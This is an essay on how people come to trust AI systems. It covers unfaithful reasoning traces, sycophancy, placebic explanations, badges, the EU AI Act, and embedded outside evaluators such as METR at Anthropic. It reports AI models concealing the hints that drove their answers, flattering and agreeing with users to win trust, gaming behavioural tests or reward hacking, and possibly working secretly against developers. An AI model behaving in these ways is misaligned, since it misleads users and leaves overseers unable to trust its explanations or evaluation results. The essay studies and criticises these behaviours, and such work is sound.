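Readers can judge whether an explanation sounds sensible much more easily than whether it is faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that language models' explanations of their own answers are highly plausible but questionably faithful. A model writes an explanation the same way it writes everything else, without access to the process that produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Models tend to agree with users and sometimes invent things, so they can give a coherent account of reasoning that never took place.

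To test whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a line of data listing that option as correct. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace would mention it. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it followed in only 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

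Many users read only the answer, which usually reveals less than the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young looked for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Both the trace and the answer contained such words in 32.4 per cent of cases, only the trace in 55.4 per cent, and neither in 11.8 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's traces disclosed the use of hints more often than any other tested model's, but its answers left the hints out in 92.5 per cent of cases. These figures probably exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the search terms included common words like "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to appear by chance in a long trace than in a short answer.

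Anthropic had stopped relying on these tests because it thought its newer models no longer followed the hints. In *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* ("cot" is chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace), the safety organisation Redwood Research tested 30 models, including ten of Anthropic's, and found that they all still did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But OpenAI, like several other companies, shows only a summary of the trace, which may have left the hint out. Redwood used an AI model to judge the traces, and the scores also depend on which model is used. A newer judge rated DeepSeek-R1's traces far more faithful than an older one did.

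Influences left out of an explanation matter most when the user takes the answer for an independent opinion. Suppose a bank asks a language model to assess a loan application, and the file contains a branch manager's note saying "probably a no". The model follows the note and recommends refusal, but gives the applicant's short time in her job as the reason. The loan officer then thinks the manager and the model reached the same conclusion separately, when the model was following the manager's note.

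An unfaithful explanation can still help someone judge an answer, and in Palod and colleagues' experiment reasoning traces helped people recognise correct answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as reports of how it reached its answer. They also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with this suggestion. Whether an explanation needs to be faithful depends on what the user wants to know. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient is ill can check the clinical evidence for a diagnosis however the model reached it, so a sound argument may be enough. A loan applicant who wants to know whether her ethnicity counted against her needs a faithful explanation.

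### Explanations with nothing in them

In a well-known experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask people at a library photocopier for the small favour of letting her copy five pages first. When she gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When she said she was in a rush, 94 per cent agreed. When she said "because I have to make copies", 93 per cent agreed, although everyone using a photocopier has to make copies.

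*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) also compared real and empty explanations, using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The real explanations said, for example, that the app used her age, weight and height to calculate her minimum calorie intake. The empty ones said that the app needed these details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

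| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad it recommended | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups were tiny and everyone in them had an IT background, so the table is only suggestive. The empty explanations also contained a promise that the recommended meal would give people the best result, since the algorithm had calculated it. People without explanations never saw that promise, which may be why none of them chose the salad. It is harder to dismiss the number who felt they understood the app after learning nothing about how it worked.

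A later experiment had the opposite result. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest had been winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI's suggestions when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. Participants tended to rely on their own intuitions, and most people probably have stronger intuitions about pop songs than about calorie algorithms.

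Poor explanations can also make people trust a system less than it deserves. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people in an image-classification experiment significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. People seem to judge an explanation by whether it resembles one they would give, but a system can be right for reasons that no human would think of.

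People can also deliberately frame explanations to mislead. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that users reported nearly the same trust in misleading explanations as in ordinary ones.

### A confident tone

Tone can change how closely people read an explanation without changing how much they say they trust it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about whether something was morally acceptable, with step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers removed a step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They also varied how confident the wording was, from "perhaps" and "might" to "obvious" and "without doubt".

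| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Confident wording lowered the odds that people would report an error by about 39 per cent compared with neutral wording, but had no detectable effect on their trust ratings. People seem to have checked confident reasoning less, so they may have trusted it more than their ratings showed. But the estimate includes people who read sound reasoning, so confident wording may also have prevented some false reports of errors.

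Park and colleagues conclude that people's trust is detached from their scrutiny of the reasoning, but their figures are more encouraging, because people who reported an error tended to trust the system less, as they should. However, about six in ten people failed to notice missing steps, which Park and colleagues also found to be the most common fault in reasoning that models produced without interference. A trace that leaves out a hint has the same fault, and readers are even less likely to notice it because the argument can still look complete.

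### Human-like names and voices

A human name and face may do less to make an AI adviser seem human than designers expect. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compares versions of an adviser that differed in name, picture and writing style. One was called David, had a photograph of a man and wrote in a personal style. Another was called bot#15789, had a picture of a computer and wrote in a distant, procedural style. David seemed more human than bot#15789, but a version with a human name and photograph that wrote in the procedural style did not. The writing style apparently made most of the difference.

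*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,400 people in several countries. Overall, a human-like design made a chatbot seem more human but no more intelligent or competent. In Egypt, India and Japan, it didn't make the chatbot seem significantly more human. The effects on trust also differed between countries, so a company can't assume that a friendly persona will win trust everywhere.

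Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, measured what people said about a voice and what they did after hearing it. Their 81 participants read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses, and then heard a recommendation from what they believed was an AI symptom checker. The same words came either in a human-like voice, with audible breaths and an occasional "ähm" (German for "um"), or in a flat, machine-like voice. Participants then chose again.

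They rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, though not more competent. But there was no sign that it changed their decisions. When the recommendation contradicted their first choice, they changed their diagnosis 45.7 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between the voices. Confident wording had the reverse effect in Park and colleagues' experiment, changing behaviour but not trust ratings. A company that relied on surveys of its users' trust would therefore misjudge which of these features affected their decisions.

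Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not treat any diagnosis as correct, so their results can't show whether people relied on good advice. Both voices also sounded fairly artificial, and a voice that people couldn't distinguish from a human's might have more influence.

### Warmth

Warm wording seems riskier than a warm voice. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time. About half of the participants saw neutral answers, and the rest saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

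People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, even though they had an incentive to be right, there was a search button on the page, and praise like "Amazing question!" is not evidence that an answer is correct. Yazan and colleagues found that some people checked every answer and others checked none. Whether someone checked an answer depended mostly on the person, for example on how much they already trusted chatbots.

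In that experiment, the researchers kept the two chatbots equally accurate. But developers who want a warm model may have to train it to be warm, and *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this training increased models' errors. The increase was about 3.4 percentage points larger when the user had stated a mistaken belief. So a warm model may give people more wrong answers and make people more likely to accept those answers.

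### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. People might trust such a model because agreement is good evidence when it comes from an independent adviser. Suppose a woman picks one of three possible diagnoses for her rash and thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of being right. She asks an adviser who doesn't know her opinion and is right 80 per cent of the time, with errors split evenly between the two wrong answers. The adviser will agree with her 80 per cent of the time if she is right and 10 per cent of the time if she is wrong. If the adviser agrees, the chance that she is right rises to 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 92 per cent.

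If the adviser always agrees with her, the chance is still 60 per cent. She has learned nothing, but the conversation may have looked the same. Participants in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' study were in this position without knowing it, because the experimenters had decided in advance whether the symptom checker would agree with them. When it agreed, their confidence rose by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale. When it disagreed, their confidence hardly changed on average, although nearly half switched to a different diagnosis.

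Sycophancy also raises trust directly. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people consulted an AI model about a personal conflict. Sycophantic replies raised their trust in the model's performance by 0.44 points and their moral trust in it by 0.55 points, compared with other replies. They also made people 2.1 points more convinced that they had been right and 1.4 points less willing to repair the relationship. Making the model more human-like also raised moral trust, but combining this with sycophancy raised it no further than sycophancy alone.

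A quarrel has no correct answer to check against, so that study can't show whether users' trust led them into error. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) is more informative because it had beginners use a language model to find faults in machine-learning programs, which either work or don't. Those given a highly sycophantic model relied on it too much and did worse. Most users did not notice that it was sycophantic.

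In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), about 1,000 people saw replies to someone describing a conflict. The replies ranged from critical to neutral to mildly supportive to "hyper-sycophantic", which glorified the user's point of view. Trust rose as the replies became mildly supportive but fell once the flattery was overt. That fits the correlation Jones and colleagues found between flattery and persuasion, provided the flattery was subtle enough. A developer who adjusted a model until users trusted it most would probably end up with one that sided with users slightly more than it should.

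### Source links, badges and "safe AI"

Links to sources help only people who open them or expect somebody else to. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, both right and wrong answers came with working links, but pages that the chatbot had linked to made up only 1 per cent of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. The search button probably drew some participants away from the links, and the experiment did not test whether unopened links raised trust. But an unopened link can hardly expose an error, and people may still take its presence as a sign that the answer has support.

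In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. But links are likely to produce unearned trust when users are in a hurry and have found earlier links to be reliable. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of a menstrual health chatbot, one user checked the name of a condition against Google results. It matched, and she concluded that "the answers to the rest of the questions will also be correct".

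A badge is evidence of reliability only if reliable systems are more likely to get it than unreliable ones. Imagine 100 apps that check moles, half of them reliable. A strict tester gives its badge to 40 of the reliable apps and 5 of the unreliable ones, so 40 of the 45 apps with that badge (89 per cent) are reliable. Another organisation sells its badge to anyone, and the makers of 40 reliable apps and 40 unreliable ones buy it. Only half of the apps with that badge are reliable, the same share as among all 100 apps. Users may be unable to tell which badge is evidence of reliability unless they know how many applicants each organisation turned away.

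Claims such as "safe AI" have a different defect, which is that they are hard to disprove. A company could call a chatbot safe because it won't help anyone build a weapon, even if it gives people the wrong dose of paracetamol. People can test a company's claim that its app misses 1 melanoma in 50, but not a promise that the app was "built with safety at its heart", so a careless company can make that promise as confidently as a careful one.

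### Accident, commerce or deception

A feature that raises trust without making a system more reliable may have been designed to fool users, but it can also arise in other ways, and the right response depends on how it arose.

| What happened | Evidence that would show it |
| --- | --- |
| Unintended effect: the designers did not know that the feature would raise trust | Records showing that they chose it for another reason, or did not choose it at all |
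| Commercial exploitation: the company knew that it raised trust and kept it for that reason | Comparisons of different versions by sign-ups or return visits, with no check on whether users accepted more errors |
| Deliberate deception: the company wanted users to believe something that it knew was false | Internal results that contradict its public claims, or instructions to hide a factor that drove decisions |

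*Designing Around Stigma* reports that the menstrual-health chatbot's apparent femininity led some users to trust it. The chatbot answered in Urdu, and because Urdu verbs have gender, it had to refer to itself as male or female. It used feminine forms, though nobody had told it to.

Experiments on users cannot distinguish accidental effects from deliberate ones. A warm greeting has the same effect on users whether a designer added it out of kindness or to stop them from checking the system's answers. Investigators would need the company's records, and it would help to know what the company did after discovering the effect. If it learns that warm wording makes people accept more errors and keeps the wording because users come back more often, it is exploiting them, even if the effect was originally an accident.

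Sycophancy can start as an accident too. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and people tend to rate pleasing replies highly, so models can learn to flatter. Yu and Rau mention concerns that this kind of feedback rewards replies that please people in the short term but are less balanced. Companies also have a commercial reason to tolerate sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, it raised people's stated likelihood of using the model again by 0.76 points. This doesn't prove that any company has kept a model sycophantic for profit, but a company that did so would be practising something very like trust enforcement, with the model's manner in place of selected facts.

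### Whether friendly features are worth their cost

Designers can reasonably reply that people benefit from systems that are pleasant to use. In a study by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, participants found the human-like voice easier to understand than the machine-like one, which matters to someone who is blind or cannot read well. Someone too embarrassed to ask a doctor about her periods may ask a chatbot that seems kind. A little reassurance can also help an upset person think clearly.

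*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of chatbots' personalities, supports part of this defence. It links human-like features to more engagement, more trust and a sense of partnership. It also warns that people may carry this trust into high-stakes situations, and recommends keeping the benefits while making the system's "bot-ness" explicit. That would help anyone who might mistake the chatbot for a person. But Yazan and colleagues' participants knew they were dealing with a chatbot, and warmth still made them agree with more wrong answers. AI disclosure, the main duty under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, is therefore not enough to prevent unearned trust.

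A better test of the defence is whether a feature benefits people without making them accept more errors. A company could show users a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without the feature, and measure how comfortable they feel and which answers they accept. On the evidence so far, human-like voices do fairly well, since people preferred them and there was no sign that they changed people's decisions. Warm wording does worse, because users already found Yazan and colleagues' neutral chatbot fairly warm. They rated its warmth 4.78 out of 7, and adding emojis and compliments raised this only to 5.66.

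A chatbot's agreement with its users is the hardest feature to defend, but designers could have it comfort people without agreeing with them. A chatbot can tell a man that an argument with his sister sounds painful without telling him he was right. That sympathy may be all the comfort he needs, and it gives him no reason to be more confident in his side of the story.

If a kind chatbot persuades 100 more people to ask about symptoms they would otherwise have ignored, the benefit could still outweigh the harm from a few extra errors. This depends on how serious the errors are and whether those people would have asked someone else. A company that uses this defence should have data to support it.

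### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The main ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Using such a technique is not enough to break the law, because further conditions must also hold:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
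- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Another part of Article 5 bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban also requires that the system materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but it does not require deception. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

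Most of the designs discussed here seem to fall outside these bans. An empty explanation that leads someone to order a salad does no significant harm. Praise such as "Amazing question!" hides nothing, and its effect on any one decision is probably too small to count as an appreciable impairment. Under the Act's recitals, ordinary commercial practices such as lawful advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

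Deliberate deception with serious consequences is much more likely to be covered by the ban. Suppose an investment chatbot invents reasons for buying its owner's worthless bonds, and customers lose their savings. The chatbot deceives customers, which keeps them from making an informed decision and causes significant harm. If it instead targeted people in debt and pressed them to gamble on the bonds, the ban on exploiting vulnerability might apply even if everything it told them were true.

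Sycophancy is harder to classify. Suppose a companion chatbot agrees with a user that he no longer needs his heart medicine, and he stops taking it. The harm is serious, and according to the recitals the provider need not have intended it. But if the model learned to agree with users from their ratings, it is less clear that the technique was "purposefully" manipulative. The argument that it was would be stronger if the provider had known about this behavior and kept it to increase use.

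Laws other than the EU AI Act cover most false badges. Article 5 of the Act applies to techniques that an AI system uses. A made-up safety award on a company's website is a misleading advertisement, which EU consumer law already prohibits whether or not the product contains AI.

### Trust without transparency

Users can come to trust a system without learning anything about it, so companies can win trust in easier ways than being transparent. Some of those ways work just as well for unreliable systems.

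The mere appearance of transparency can also persuade people. In a study by Eiband and colleagues, participants felt that they understood an app after reading the circular explanation that it needed their details because it needed them. This complicates the evidence that explanations raise trust, because an experiment that compares a real explanation with none cannot show whether people responded to its content or just to its presence. Eiband and colleagues suggest also testing an empty explanation, as medical researchers test a placebo. A bank could do the same before adding explanations to its loan-scoring system. If loan officers trusted the scores as much after reading "the algorithm has considered all relevant factors" as after reading the real reasons, the bank would know that the reasons themselves were not increasing their trust.

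## Whether outside checkers can stand in for users

Few users can tell a real explanation from an empty one, or a badge with strict requirements from one that anybody can buy. Experts could instead look inside AI systems while users trust the experts. Airline passengers similarly rely on others to inspect the engines, and most would learn nothing if they looked themselves. Von Eschenbach's patient also trusts his doctor and leaves others to check the machine.

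### Why publishing more is not enough

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued against expecting transparency to restore trust in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*. Companies and public bodies had become far more open, yet people said they trusted them less, even while they went on depending on them. O'Neill's explanation is that deception damages trust much more than secrecy does. Relatives often trust one another deeply without disclosing their finances or health problems. Openness reduces secrecy but can leave deception in place, and people who know that everything they write will become public may write more evasively. Large amounts of information are also of little use to anyone who can't sort and assess them.

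In a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, she added that people should aim to trust only the trustworthy, rather than simply to trust more. To do so, they need to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. They may be right to trust a good primary school teacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. Anyone who wants to be trusted should therefore give others evidence they can use. One way is to become vulnerable to them, as a shop does when it promises refunds with no questions asked. The maker of a mole app could promise to compensate every user whose melanoma the app misses. Even someone who knows no statistics can see that this promise would ruin the company if its app missed a lot of cancers.

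O'Neill wanted knowledgeable, independent people to judge the work of institutions, rather than requiring everyone to do their own checking. She thought league tables and performance targets were a poor substitute because they distort the work they measure.

### What a checker needs

Someone who checks an AI system for its users makes O'Neill's judgement on their behalf. For users to have good reason to accept the result, the checker should meet roughly five conditions:

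- Access: the checker can see whatever bears on the question, including things the company would rather hide.
- Competence: the checker can tell a good result from a misleading one.
- Independence: the checker loses nothing by reaching an unwelcome conclusion.
- Freedom to publish: users, or people acting for them, can find out what the checker found and on what evidence.
- Consequences: somebody can make the company act if the checker finds a fault.

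AI companies and their assessors accept much of this. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations inside companies may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### METR inside Anthropic

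METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

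METR published its first big assessment from inside Anthropic on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

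In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its work a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement may well have been true, but nobody who had only the public report could have seen how close the estimate was to two.

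METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in print. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers who can't assess the evidence can at least see that METR is willing to contradict the company that gives it access.

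The arrangement is weaker on freedom to publish. Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. For the November assessment, Anthropic's removal rights were broader, covering any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

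That loss matters because METR's conclusions can depend heavily on private evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the published evidence. An outside expert, however competent, may therefore be unable to reproduce METR's reasoning from the public documents alone.

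Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report. White (2026) refused for the company on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne seems right, because a second reader who had seen the evidence could tell the public whether METR's summary was fair without revealing it to competitors.

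Whether METR is independent depends on the standard. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts that employees of the leading ones make or direct, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because of personal ties. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants normally have to step aside from auditing people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the same rules.

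Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The comparison with bank examiners fails here because an examiner works for a government that can fine a bank or shut it down, whereas METR can publish, complain about redactions or leave. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Still, publishing has some effect, because Byrne would have had nothing to ask for without METR's report.

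### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to measure). METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

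Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the company's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be useful for safety, but a contractor that reports mostly to the company does not stand in for its users.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe terms that differ from METR's at Anthropic.

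| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Six people, with tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can ask to remove | Information in set categories; in the November assessment, anything non-public | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
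| What the assessor can say about removals | Whether findings depended on them, and whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. Its staff will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with influence over the company will read even the unpublished results.

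Apollo Research has a different restriction. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team skipped a safety test. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited the conclusions.

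OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. This may be reasonable if a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit before engineers fix it. But companies now replace their models every few months, so after a long delay, users could be reading about a model they no longer use.

Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangements but says they fall short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Heavy redaction is avoidable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except in cases it noted in the report.

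### What assessors can competently check

A checker with full access and freedom to publish may still lack a reliable method. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An aircraft inspector can compare a cracked turbine blade with a written limit, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on behavioural tests because its training taught it to game them.

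Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concludes that evidence about risk should be public, because safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on experts' opaque judgement. Publishing the evidence would be useful even if ordinary users never read it, since other experts could use it to find out whether METR's methods work. Redaction also does more harm in AI than in a mature field, where readers already know what a competent inspection involves.

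These assessors also answer questions that most users don't ask. Someone who shows a chatbot a photo of her rash wants to know how often it misdiagnoses rashes, and METR's work on the speed of research at Anthropic doesn't cover that. The loan officer needs someone to check her bank's scoring system on applicants like hers. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems might eventually help with that.

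### What developers publish themselves

Outside checkers would have less to do if companies published more, but companies seem to have disclosed less in 2025. Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their main AI models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, Anthropic and OpenAI scored below 50, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

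Both the list of companies and the questions changed between the two editions, so the fall in the average probably overstates how much any one company reduced its disclosure. The gap between IBM and the others is harder to attribute to these changes, and it suggests that a company can answer most of the questions if it wants to.

The index measures how much companies disclose, not how good their models are, so a developer could score well by publishing a thorough account of an unreliable model. The index also relies largely on the companies' own documents, so it would not have revealed the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates in August. A METR employee with the private report could spot that difference, but METR covers only a few companies and a narrow set of questions. Neither the index nor METR provides the error rates that a patient or loan officer most needs.

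### Whether users respond

Outside checkers might win trust that AI companies can't win themselves. In a 2024 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 53 per cent of people worldwide said they trusted AI companies, down from 61 per cent five years earlier. In the United States, the figure had fallen from 50 to 35 per cent. People who distrust a company have good reason to discount what it says about its own models, and they could give more weight to what an outsider says.

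People say that outside checks would make them trust AI more. In a 2023 survey of 17 countries by the University of Queensland and the accountancy firm KPMG, about three-quarters said they would be more willing to trust AI systems that had safeguards such as monitoring for accuracy. But people who say in a survey that they want safeguards may never look for them when they use a chatbot.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) offers more direct evidence from interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 about labels showing that an auditor had approved an AI system. The labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, more so when the stakes were high. The interviews suggest that labels can ease worries about privacy and data protection but do less to ease doubts about how well a system performs.

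The study shows that labels can raise trust, but people were judging described situations and had no right or wrong outputs to accept or reject, so it can't show whether labels improve calibration. Researchers could test this by giving people systems of differing quality, putting a strict auditor's labels on some of them, and measuring whether people relied more on the good systems and less on the bad ones.

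Evidence from websites suggests that relying on outside checkers can mislead users. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe wasn't strict enough to keep them out. Shoppers who trusted sealed sites more were therefore worse at judging which sites to trust than shoppers who ignored the seals. A stricter scheme from the Better Business Bureau, an American business association, did not have this problem.

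Even a strict label describes only a classifier's overall record, so it can help a hospital choose between two mole classifiers but can't help a dermatologist spot a wrong result for a particular patient. The label might even lead her to check less carefully.

### Trusting institutions instead

Critics can object that outside checking only moves the problem. Users who couldn't judge a chatbot now have to judge METR, which most of them have never heard of. If they need another organisation to vouch for METR, they will need a third to vouch for that one.

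The usual reply is that trust in medicine and aviation already works like this. A passenger may have good reason to board a plane even if she can't name the regulator that certified it. She knows that planes rarely crash, that crashes make the news, and that authorities ground aircraft they think unsafe. She can assess this evidence about the whole arrangement without knowing any engineering. It resembles the signs of reliability that Durán and Formanek accept in place of insight into a computation.

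But these institutions also fail. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The UK's General Medical Council registered Zholia Alemi as a doctor on the basis of a forged degree certificate, and her patients could reasonably assume that somebody had checked her qualifications. In both cases, people trusted an institution that had relied too much on the party it was supposed to check.

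The reply shows that users can have good grounds for trusting a system they don't understand, but not that AI's present checkers provide those grounds. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, whereas METR and Transluce cannot withdraw a model. A crash is also obvious, while an applicant whom an AI system wrongly refuses may never learn that it made a mistake. And nobody can wait for a long record of failures to judge the checkers when the risk is that people lose control of AI altogether.

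Outside checking is most promising where errors are soon discovered. An independent laboratory could compare a mole classifier's results with biopsies every month and publish the comparisons. After a few years, patients would have good evidence of how reliable both the classifier and the laboratory are.

Elsewhere, the chain of checkers has to end with facts that users, or journalists and legislators acting for them, can establish themselves. They can find out who pays the checker, what the company removed from the report, and whether the checker has ever published something the company disliked. This requires openness about the checker, but not access to a neural network. METR does fairly well on all three points, and Byrne's letters show that people will follow up when METR says evidence is missing.
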